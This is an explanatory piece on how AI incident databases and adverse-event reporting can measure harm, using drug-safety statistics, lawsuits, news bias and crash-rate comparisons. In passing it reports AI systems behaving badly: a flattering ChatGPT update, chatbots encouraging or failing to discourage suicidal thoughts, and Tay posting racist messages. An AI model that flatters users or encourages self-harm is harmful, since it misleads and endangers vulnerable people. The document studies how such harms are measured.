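Doctors first noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount this history and argue that breaking down the reports in VAERS, the US vaccine-reporting system, by age and sex early on would have identified the affected group sooner.

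VAERS could not supply a reliable rate, however. In 2021, Guy Witberg and colleagues calculated one from the records of an Israeli health organisation, which showed how many members had been vaccinated and which of them had developed myocarditis. They found 54 cases among more than 2.5 million vaccinated members, or about 2 per 100,000. Among males aged 16 to 29, the rate was about 11 per 100,000. Estimating how many of these cases the vaccine caused would still require a comparison with similar unvaccinated people.

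### Missing fields in AI databases

An analyst computing a reporting odds ratio for a chatbot would have trouble filling in the first row of the table. Drug reports use standard codes for active ingredients, but an AI entry may name only "ChatGPT", which has run on many models. If a faulty update triples a chatbot's harm reports for one week and the weekly rate is otherwise steady, the yearly total rises by only about 4 percent. An analyst with version codes could easily find the bad week.

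The second row is harder to fix. A drug database contains reports about thousands of products and all kinds of complaints, so it gives a rough idea of what people report in general. AI databases contain mostly newsworthy harms, and their mix depends heavily on what else is in the news. Suppose a database has 50 incidents involving one chatbot, 10 of them suicides, and 1,000 involving all other AI systems, 20 of them suicides. The ratio is (10/40) / (20/980), or about 12, largely because most of the other 1,000 incidents are deepfakes and car crashes. If 100 of them involve rival chatbots, and 18 of those are suicides, comparing the chatbot only with its rivals gives (10/40) / (18/82), or about 1.1.

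Drug forms also record whether a doctor, a patient or a company sent the report, so an analyst can check whether a signal persists in doctors' reports alone. By contrast, most contributors to the AIID submit an incident after coming across an article about it, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They also found that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, so a sudden rise in submissions could reflect one contributor having more free time rather than an increase in incidents.

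AI entries often lack dates of use too, and give only the date of the event or the first article. A drug report can state when the patient started and stopped taking the drug, and a cluster of reactions in the first week is a useful clue. The OECD monitor can also split one event into several, because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window and follow-up stories can appear months later.

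Dai and colleagues argue that the deeper problem with news-based databases is that they mix events involving every sort of AI system. They cite an AIID entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The complaint was that the police used it at all, so the entry describes no specific failure that could be counted with others. In their view, such databases allow little more than rough tallies of news events.

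### Proposals for AI adverse-event reporting

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, recommended that a government agency collect reports of AI harms much as the FDA does for drugs. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The agency would pass reports to regulators that already know the relevant field, such as health or transport. It would begin with a narrowly defined set of harms, because reporting systems with broad criteria have sometimes been overwhelmed by irrelevant reports.

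That advice is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it conflicts with a benefit described in the same report, finding harms that nobody anticipated. A narrow list would also leave the agency without the ordinary complaints it needs for comparison when calculating the odds ratio. Voluntary user reports could supply them if the agency let users report anything.

Bommasani and colleagues also propose that a developer might be exempt from mandatory reporting if it tests a product enough before release and publishes a summary. This could distort the data, because the exempt product would have fewer reports than its rivals even if it harmed as many people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that reporting can't replace randomised trials or large studies, and that compliance is low even in some mandatory systems, including vaccine reporting.

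Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, pesticides and nuclear power. They found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report mistakes voluntarily. They propose separate systems for the two purposes.

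They also recommend collecting reports from several groups. In a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, air traffic staff contributed 7 percent of the reports in the federal database and added details to another 7 percent filed by others. Records of an AI incident are similarly scattered among users, developers and the businesses that deploy the system. But if all three groups report the same event, it counts three times in cell a unless the reports share a case number.

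Developers can't always contribute incident reports, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer never sees what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want New York's reporting rules to cover everyone in the chain of deployment. They also point out that no standards yet exist for reporting or analysing AI incidents, so separate reporting systems could easily end up with data that can't be combined.

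Dai and colleagues propose a narrower approach, which they call aggregated individual reporting. Each reporting system collects reports about a single AI product from the people it affects. The system's operator decides in advance what pattern would trigger action, then combines the reports over time. In one of their examples, a nonprofit collects complaints from people who applied to a bank for loans and looks for groups that complain unusually often.

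Suppose 30 percent of the bank's applicants are Black, but Black applicants send 50 percent of the complaints. If the bank treated everyone alike, Black applicants would have to be 2.3 times as likely as others to complain about the same treatment (0.7/0.3). The nonprofit could survey a sample of rejected applicants to estimate the actual ratio. If it is well below 2.3, discrimination becomes a much better explanation.

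Combining reports also affects whether anyone responds. Dai and colleagues compare two problems with ChatGPT in spring 2025. Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread quickly on Twitter, where likes and reposts worked as a crude count, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Accounts of "spiritual delusions" appeared as separate stories on Reddit and in magazines, and the researchers found no comparable public response. They acknowledge that the second problem was also harder to fix.

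Who runs the system also matters. If OpenAI ran it, the company could match a complaint to a chat log and a model version within minutes, but it could also ignore an embarrassing result. An outside group would be freer to publish, but would not know how many people had used the product.

### Separating harm from exposure

Without that number, a rising count is hard to interpret. The number of incidents in a database is roughly

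exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded.

Suppose a database records twice as many chatbot incidents as the year before. If people used chatbots three times as much and journalists were 1.5 times as likely to cover a case, harm per use fell by more than half, to 2 / (3 × 1.5) = 0.44 of the previous year's rate.

Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, designed a method for estimating exposure and harm separately. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the risk event to count and T the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

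1. direct measurement from an authoritative source
2. an estimate pieced together from partial sources
3. a range from experts
4. no estimate, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree

They tried the method on chatbots and self-harm. The subjects were conversations between US users and chatbots, and an opportunity arose when a user sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The two periods were 2024 and 2025.

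No direct measurement existed, so they made an estimate from other figures. They used ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the share of its users in the United States to estimate that US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these numbers by 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They put the share of harmful responses at 60 percent through July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and 8 percent from October, after an update.

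| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Harmful conversations rose by two-thirds, but relevant conversations tripled. Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "mitigating" because exposure grew while harm per unit of exposure fell. They call a trend "escalating" if harm per unit of exposure rises while exposure grows or stays level.

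To reflect their uncertainty, the researchers ran a simulation that assumed a 95 percent chance that each harm figure was within a factor of 2 of the truth and each exposure figure within a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6 percent to mitigating, 31.6 percent to unclassifiable and 9.8 percent to escalating. The 58.6 percent isn't a reliable probability that chatbots became safer, because both factors are rough guesses and the simulation treats the harm and exposure errors as independent, even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a percentage.

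### Testing the chatbot estimate

The whole fall from 60 to 33 percent comes from OpenAI's account of how its own models improved. Mengesha and colleagues assumed no improvement before August 2025. If the number of users grew steadily that year, about 44 percent of the relevant conversations took place by the end of July, 20 percent in August and September, and 36 percent after that. The average is 0.44 × 60 + 0.20 × 20 + 0.36 × 8, or 33 percent.

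OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported those percentages, warns against using them this way. The company tested its models on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The real share of harmful responses in 2024 may have been far below 60 percent, in which case the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million would be too high by the same proportion.

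If the estimates were wrong by the same factor in both years, the trend wouldn't change. If the true shares were a tenth of the estimates, for example, they would have fallen from 6 to 3.3 percent. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument for comparing periods instead of relying on totals. It works only if the error stays constant, and OpenAI's measurements differ on how much its models improved. The drop from 60 to 8 percent is an 87 percent reduction, but clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found that the updated GPT-5 gave only 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. Applying that smaller reduction to every conversation from August onwards gives a harmful share of 43 percent for 2025.

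Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. If they accounted for 35 percent of conversations in 2025 and stayed at 60 percent, the overall share would again be about 43 percent. With both changes, it would be about 49 percent, which is still an improvement but less than half the size of the original estimate. There would be no improvement if OpenAI's models had improved only on OpenAI's tests, and outsiders have no random sample of real conversations to check this.

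The exposure figures have a similar weakness. OpenAI published the 0.15 percent figure in October 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years and to every company. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots, the true share was lower in 2024 and exposure grew more than threefold. The figure also counts users per week, so someone who had five such conversations in a week counts once.

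Yearly totals also hide a reversal. If the number of users grew steadily, the same inputs give roughly 650,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and 130,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period. A regulator in January 2026 would have been more interested in the apparent four-fifths drop by December than in the increase in the yearly total.

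The more basic limitation is that the study counts responses, not injuries. OpenAI labels any answer that does not fully comply with its guidelines "undesired", so a clumsy reply to a crisis can count the same as one that encourages suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

Deaths could therefore have followed a different trend. Suppose 1 in 100,000 harmful conversations contributed to a death in 2024. That would be 24 deaths, or 6 per million relevant conversations. If the updates removed mostly mild failures, the remaining ones might be twice as likely, on average, to contribute to a death. The 4 million harmful conversations of 2025 would then have contributed to 80 deaths, or 6.7 per million relevant conversations, and the trend would be escalating. The estimate also leaves out any deaths that chatbots prevented.

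### How the raw counts failed

Despite its weaknesses, the estimate is much better than a count of database entries. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AIID for incidents that matched their question and estimate how many harms each involved. The search found 2 incidents with an estimated 2 harms in 2024, and 12 incidents with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms in 2025.

Six of the 12 incidents in 2025 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were safety tests in which researchers drew out harmful answers, and three were composite entries covering many events or a general warning. Two of the composites accounted for nearly all of the increase. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers.

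Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum, reasoning that true harm can't be lower than recorded harm. But OpenAI's statement about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts is evidence of exposure. Those users did not necessarily receive harmful answers, and counting them as harmed makes the supposed minimum too high. The researchers' software is also meant to give no result when either period has fewer than three matching incidents. Since 2024 had two, the AIID could not have shown a trend in either direction under that rule.

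The OECD monitor had a different problem, because many of the articles it matched were about the same few deaths, the lawsuits that followed, or chatbots in general. Its matches rose nearly tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Better classification by the language model would not have prevented this, because the articles were about the right subject.

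Deliberate harms are even harder to express as a rate, because scammers don't report their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies.

### Crashes per mile

Driverless cars are an easier case because US companies must report crashes under a 2021 federal order, and distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles, and the simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent.

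Even this trend is less certain than it looks. The government relaxed the reporting order during 2025, and the researchers did not adjust for some minor crashes no longer being reportable. They also had to estimate mileage from industry figures, because companies don't have to report it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, had to discard most of the crash reports it collected to make a fair comparison with human drivers. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers started with reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of redundant records, along with events that were not real crashes or did not involve active automation on a public road, which left 736 crashes. Because human drivers don't report every scrape, the researchers then kept only the 22 percent that they judged an ordinary person would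 have reported to the police.

Waymo was the only company that published its driverless mileage, so the institute could count crashes for Cruise and Zoox but could not calculate their crash rates. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance in the same places, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. The difference ranged from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

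Waymo publishes a more recent comparison of its own, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check most of the work because the company lists the federal report behind each crash and publishes its mileage by location. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had already described the method in a peer-reviewed journal. It matches human crashes to Waymo's by vehicle type, road type and place. Matching by place matters because the human injury benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco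 as in Phoenix.

The injury benchmark also includes an upward adjustment, because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The comparison doesn't show how the cars would do on motorways or in snow, because it leaves out both.

Even with a good denominator, two rates can't be compared if they count different things. Nationally, human drivers have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the rate of vehicles in those crashes is 3.3 per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make the company look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

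The choice of benchmark also affects the result for Tesla. According to EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), the company's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. That is four times the human rate if people crash every 229,000 miles, Tesla's figure for minor collisions, and almost nine times if they crash every 500,000, a figure attributed to the federal road-safety agency. Neither comparison uses data cleaned the way the insurance institute cleaned its data. Fourteen crashes is also a small enough count that chance could have produced it if the expected number were anywhere from about 8 to 23.

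For chatbots, the nearest equivalent to mileage would be a monthly count of conversations about self-harm for each model version. Outside clinicians could grade a random sample of the replies, which would replace the 60 percent from OpenAI's hardest tests with a figure for ordinary use. Finding out whether harmful replies lead to injuries would require a further study that linked chatbot use to health records, with users' consent, and included people who never came to harm.

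## How lawsuits and news coverage shape the record

Two equally harmful products can have very different shares of their harms recorded, and a product's share can change within months when lawyers or journalists take an interest in it. Drug-safety researchers have measured some of these distortions. There is less measurement of them for AI, but the same pressures apply.

### The chance of reaching a database

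A harm reaches a database only if someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and makes it public, and the editors then admit it. Mengesha and colleagues divide the path into six steps and point out that biases at successive steps multiply. With four steps, the chance that a database records a harm is

P(noticed) × P(linked to AI) × P(made public) × P(admitted),

where each probability applies only to harms that passed the steps before it.

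Suppose a chatbot and a credit-scoring model have the same number of users and each harms 1,000 of them in a year.

| | Chatbot | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | 80% | 40% |
| Someone links it to AI | 50% | 25% |
| Someone makes it public | 50% | 25% |
| Editors admit it | 50% | 40% |
| Harms recorded out of 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The chatbot looks ten times as harmful, although the two rates of harm are equal. No single step differs by more than a factor of two, so an analyst who examined only one step could easily decide the bias was tolerable.

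The number of recorded harms can also rise without any increase in actual harm. If a new law made lenders tell rejected applicants that a model had scored them, the share of harms that someone links to AI might triple to 75 percent. The credit model would then have 30 recorded harms instead of 10, and credit scoring would appear to have become much more harmful in the year after the law.

### Tenofovir and osteonecrosis

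Because US drug reports record who sent them, researchers can see how much of a signal comes from lawyers. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, is the subject of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney damage. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched 20.7 million US reports for osteonecrosis, in which bone dies after losing its blood supply. They tried to exclude cases in the jaw, which are mostly linked to other drugs, and compared the reporting odds ratio for tenofovir across reporters and countries.

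| Reports used | Osteonecrosis cases | Reporting odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, all reporters | 7,027 | 157.9 | 153.4–162.6 |
| US, health professionals only | 148 | 6.33 | 5.38–7.45 |
| Canada | 3 | 6.24 | 2.00–19.4 |
| Japan | 18 | 10.5 | 6.60–16.8 |

Lawyers had sent 84.5 percent of the 7,027 US cases and none of the three Canadian ones. The Canadian figure is too imprecise to confirm anything on its own, but even the top of its interval is far below 157.9. Qi and colleagues caution that the countries also differ in their patients, treatments and coding, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of litigation. Still, litigation is by far the most plausible explanation for most of a 25-fold gap between two groups reporting to the same US database.

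The association did not disappear, however, as all three of the lower estimates are well above 1. HIV itself is associated with osteonecrosis, which accounts for part of the excess. When the researchers compared tenofovir with other drugs only in Japanese reports about HIV patients, the ratio fell from 10.5 to 2.75, with an interval from 1.26 to 6.00. A modest link between the drug and the bone damage may therefore be real, and dismissing the whole signal as a product of litigation would go too far.

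The same adjustment worked badly on the US data, where the ratio was still 27.5 among reports about HIV patients. The people lawyers had recruited also had HIV, so restricting the analysis to HIV patients kept their reports in.

Deleting the reports marked as coming from lawyers doesn't solve the problem either. Qi and colleagues had found 47 drugs with a signal for osteonecrosis, and 46 of the signals remained after that deletion. Many of those drugs had few reports from lawyers, so it isn't surprising that most signals remained. But signals also remained for tenofovir and two drugs often combined with it in one pill, emtricitabine and efavirenz, even though lawyers had sent about 80 percent of the cases for these drugs. Law firms' clients often report as consumers, or their reports arrive through the manufacturer with the occupation left blank. Without the lawyers' reports, tenofovir would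 still have 1,090 cases, only 148 of them from health professionals.

### Under-reporting and publicity

A report from a lawyer may be true. The client may well have taken tenofovir and developed osteonecrosis, and without the lawsuit nobody would have told the regulator.

A publicity campaign can produce a large signal from true reports, even if injuries don't increase, because most suspected drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94 percent went unreported. If 6 in 100 patients with a reaction normally report it, and a campaign persuades 50 in 100 to do so, reports rise more than eightfold. If everyone reported, they would rise almost 17-fold.

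Drug companies also prompt reports. In Japan, their representatives regularly visit hospitals during a new drug's first six months on the market to ask about side effects. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, studied 5,967 reactions to five drugs from one manufacturer. For all five, the share of reactions that reached the company within two weeks was larger during the visit period than in the following six months. After the visits stopped, serious reactions made up a larger share of reports, possibly because doctors no longer bothered to mention minor ones. A drug could therefore seem to become more dangerous just because doctors were asked about it less often. The researchers had no comparison drug without visits, so they could not rule out other changes over a drug's first two years.

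Publicity about one product can also make other products look safer, an effect called masking. Suppose a small chatbot has 50 incidents, 5 of them suicides, and its rivals together have 200, 20 of them suicides. The reporting odds ratio for the small chatbot is (5/45) / (20/180), or 1. If lawyers then bring 100 suits over suicides involving the market leader, the ratio falls to (5/45) / (120/180), or 0.17, and the small chatbot appears unusually safe.

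Qi and colleagues found masking on this scale. They checked 34 common drugs with no plausible link to osteonecrosis, which should have had ratios near 1, and found a median of 0.16. After they removed reports about the litigated HIV drugs and about a group of bone drugs, the median rose to 0.38, and 43 more drug names met the criteria for a signal. Most were drugs for patients who are already prone to osteonecrosis, such as people with leukaemia, so the new signals are leads at best, but nobody could have followed them up while the other reports hid them.

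### Hair loss, eye damage and vaccines

Reports from health professionals are not a neutral standard. In *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia*, Yajima and Uesawa (2026) studied reports of hair loss after cancer drugs. For docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, the odds ratio was 58.31 with reports from everyone and 3.68 with reports from health professionals only. Consumers and lawyers each sent about 14,000 reports, while health professionals sent 1,408. Reports from outside the medical professions rose sharply after late 2016, around the start of mass litigation over permanent hair loss, while those from health professionals stayed fairly level.

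Litigation probably inflated the higher ratio, but the lower one, 3.68, may well be too low. Doctors expect patients on docetaxel to lose their hair, so they have little reason to report it. Docetaxel is a well-known cause of severe hair loss, yet in health professionals' reports it ranked far below palbociclib, a newer cancer drug with a ratio of 11.34. Patients are also better placed than an oncologist to know whether their hair grew back two years later. Yajima and Uesawa therefore recommend analysing the two groups of reports separately instead of discarding one.

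A high share of reports from lawyers doesn't show whether a harm is real. Lawyers' reports about pentosan, a drug for bladder pain, followed a credible medical finding. In 2018, ophthalmologists described an unusual kind of retinal damage in long-term users, and later observational studies supported the link. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Post-marketing safety of pentosan polysulfate sodium*, found that annual reports rose from 221 in 2020 to 1,026 in 2022, and that lawyers had sent 49.2 percent of the cases. An analyst who discounted the eye damage because of that share would have underestimated a probable danger to patients' sight.

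The US vaccine-reporting system, VAERS, is the opposite example. In 2006, Michael Goodman and James Nordin found a steep rise in litigation-related VAERS reports, including many about autism and about thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative. Large controlled studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. In both cases lawyers sent many reports, and only studies outside the reporting system could show which harm to take seriously.

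### What news coverage favours

Journalists choose stories that their readers will find new, alarming or close to home. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equivalent coverage in US media. A database that relied on those media would greatly underrepresent African disasters relative to Eastern European ones.

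Coverage also changes over time. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a study of aviation records, news attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even though accidents became rarer, so counting news stories would have understated how much safer flying had become. Official records also have gaps. Only 57 percent of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report, even though aviation has dedicated investigators and an international treaty that requires investigations.

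*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes two opposing effects of attention on the AIID's incident count. Growing public interest brings in more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests, without having measured it, that the second effect is much larger. If so, the number of harms could be rising even when the count is flat.

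Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2025 and found that the reports came almost exclusively from English-language media. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35 percent of incidents. *Whose Risks Count* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' disclosures to US investors, found that OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. ChatGPT's huge number of users must explain some of this, and reporters' interest in OpenAI probably explains some too, but the count doesn't show how much each contributes.

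A few enthusiastic contributors can also create an apparent pattern. Seven AIID incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. Richards and colleagues noted that a small team of the database's editors had submitted many of the reports on these incidents. The incidents may all be serious, but their number could reflect the editors' interests as much as the product's failures.

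Diffuse and administrative harms are the most likely to be missing from incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a harm that is unlikely to be included, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern. Atherton and McGregor also warn that the AIID probably under-represents harms that happen inside private organisations or through ordinary administration. The tenant in the housing-office example, for example, may never learn that a fraud model flagged her.

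Incident counts can understate administrative harms even when they come to light. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model. Under the AIID's rules, a connected series of harms like this can count as one incident, just as a single lawyer's invented citation does.

These gaps carry over into research that combines databases. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assembled 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD's automated news monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AIID 47. The most common harms were psychological or concerned children's dignity and how others portrayed them. Fake nude images of classmates are one example, and they can make news once a parent finds them. A tutoring app that gradually weakened pupils' reading would be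 much harder to report as an event. Jiao and colleagues sensibly present their figures as counts of coded incidents and avoid causal claims.

### Who responds to an incident

Events after an incident also affect how much of it gets recorded. Official statements from the companies involved are rare in the AIID, where Richards and colleagues found only five that a developer or deployer had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a report by the operator of a security robot that had run into a toddler. The five statements gave little technical detail.

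Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. One organisation had both built and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer were about three times as common among those with responses as in the whole database. Victims, campaigners and legislators responded to these incidents because there was no known company to do so.

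At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students reportedly circulated AI-generated nude images of girls in their class. Although the police had not recovered any of the images, parents organised, a student met members of Congress, and editors tagged 21 responses to the incident. By contrast, Richards and colleagues found little reaction to harms caused by government agencies, even wrongful arrests. The length of an entry therefore partly depends on how well the people affected can organise and attract attention.

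Detroit was an exception among the wrongful arrests. Its police tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

### What lawsuits bring out and settlements close

Litigation distorts incident counts, but it is one of the few ways to get evidence from a company that doesn't want to release it. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. This can produce the logs, test results and internal messages that databases usually lack.

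After a Tesla killed a pedestrian in Florida in 2019, the company said it could not find key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible. Without the lawsuit, nobody would have had much reason to examine the computer, and the public record might have ended with the company's statement.

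Lawsuits can also expose administrative harm that journalists tend to miss. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's hiring software discriminated against him and others because of their age. Individual applicants seldom know why they were turned down. In a 2025 ruling, the judge cited Workday's statement that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software in the period at issue. The figure is rare public evidence about exposure to the software, though it doesn't show that the software discriminated against anyone.

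Much of the evidence exchanged in discovery stays out of public view. Judges routinely approve protective orders, which bar the parties from sharing confidential documents, and can seal evidence that a party files. In *Raine*, OpenAI quoted little of the teenager's chat history in its answer and filed the transcripts under seal. Privacy was a good reason to seal them, but outsiders can see only the excerpts each side chose to make public. Many companies' terms of service also require private arbitration of disputes, which usually leaves no public file.

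Settlements can end a case before the evidence comes out. Companies probably settle more often when their own documents are damaging, because they then have the most to gain. Suppose 30 of 100 lawsuits against a company would uncover such documents, and the company settles 24 of those early, along with 14 of the other 70. The public then sees the evidence in 62 cases, and it is damaging in only 6 of them, or about 10 percent instead of 30. A researcher who studied only the cases that reached trial would greatly underestimate how often the lawsuits involved damaging documents.

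Plaintiffs' lawyers add a bias in the other direction when they choose which cases to bring. They look for severe injuries, sympathetic clients and a defendant that can pay. The suits over chatbots and suicide are therefore a poor guide to the typical chatbot conversation about suicide, even if every allegation is true.

### Checking for a distorted record

An analyst can start by grouping incidents by how they first became public. Suppose chatbot A has 60 incidents and chatbot B has 20, but 45 of A's and 5 of B's came to light through lawsuits. Without those, each has 15, so the threefold difference comes entirely from lawsuits. A may still be less safe, since lawyers may have focused on it because it harmed more people. The analyst should publish the comparison both with and without the incidents that lawsuits revealed.

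Separating reports by who first made the allegation is harder for AI than for drugs, because most people who submit reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID) are passing on a news story. The story may rest entirely on a complaint that a law firm sent to a journalist, so the analyst would have to trace each incident back to its original source. AI also has no large group comparable to the doctors who report drug harms. Regulators, coroners and hospital staff come closest, but they submit few reports.

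Comparing countries can help if litigation is less common in one of them. Qi and colleagues set conditions for such a comparison:

- The analyst should measure how many reports come from lawyers in the second country's database, and not assume the number is low because there are few lawsuits.
- Both databases should define the harm in the same way, as far as their coding allows.
- The second database should have at least three cases, and the analyst should give the margin of error.
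- The fairest comparison is often with health professionals' reports from the first country, because some databases contain few reports from consumers.

For AI, the analyst would also need to allow for differences in news coverage. Suppose a chatbot has 10 times as many recorded suicides per user in the United States as in Japan, and 4 times as many recorded privacy breaches per user. Broader coverage of American incidents might explain a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 2.5 could come from litigation, a real difference in harm, or coverage that favours suicides in particular. Matsuda and colleagues similarly warn against comparing drug reports across countries or periods without considering how each system collects them.

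Agreement between AI databases is weaker evidence than agreement between countries. If the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor all show a surge in chatbot incidents, the surge in all three may come from the same few news stories.

An analyst looking for jumps after publicity should plot incidents twice, once by the date they happened and once by the date the database added them. Suppose a database adds 40 chatbot incidents in the month after a famous lawsuit, and 30 of them happened over the previous two years. Most of the jump is in reporting, because the lawsuit led people to report old cases. If nearly all of the 40 had happened that month, a faulty chatbot update would be a more plausible cause.

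When AIID editors can't establish when an event happened, Atherton and McGregor allow them to use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, or even of the first news report. A rise in lawsuits can then look like a rise in harm when incidents are plotted by date. The analyst should set those entries aside, which may require reading the reports, because an entry doesn't always include an explanation of its date. Merging duplicate company names can also change a company's total without any new incidents, so the analyst should keep a dated copy of the data.

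### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from both of two lists.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the number of incidents on each list, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the first should contain the same share of the second list as of all incidents. So m/n₂ = n₁/N, and

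N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one list has 120 incidents, another has 80, and 24 are on both. The first list contains 30 percent of the second, so it probably contains about 30 percent of all incidents, and the total is about 400. The two lists together hold 176 different incidents, which leaves about 224 on neither list.

The calculation assumes that every incident is equally likely to appear on a given list, and that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. Databases that rely on news violate both assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources.

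Suppose 1,000 incidents occur, of which 200 get wide news coverage and 800 get very little. Two databases each record half of the well-covered incidents and 2.5 percent of the others, so each lists 100 + 20, or 120. About 50 incidents will be on both lists, nearly all of them well covered. The formula gives an estimate of 120 × 120 / 50, or 288, when the true figure is 1,000. The estimate is too low because both databases draw mostly on the same 200 well-covered incidents, and the resulting overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

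The estimate can also be much too high. If an analyst fails to recognise half of the 24 shared incidents in the earlier example, m falls to 12 and the estimate doubles to 800. This could easily happen with the OECD monitor, which sometimes splits one event into several entries under different titles. The estimate also tends to be too high when incidents on one list are less likely to appear on the other. For instance, a list of lawsuits and a list of complaints to a regulator might overlap very little if most people choose only one route.

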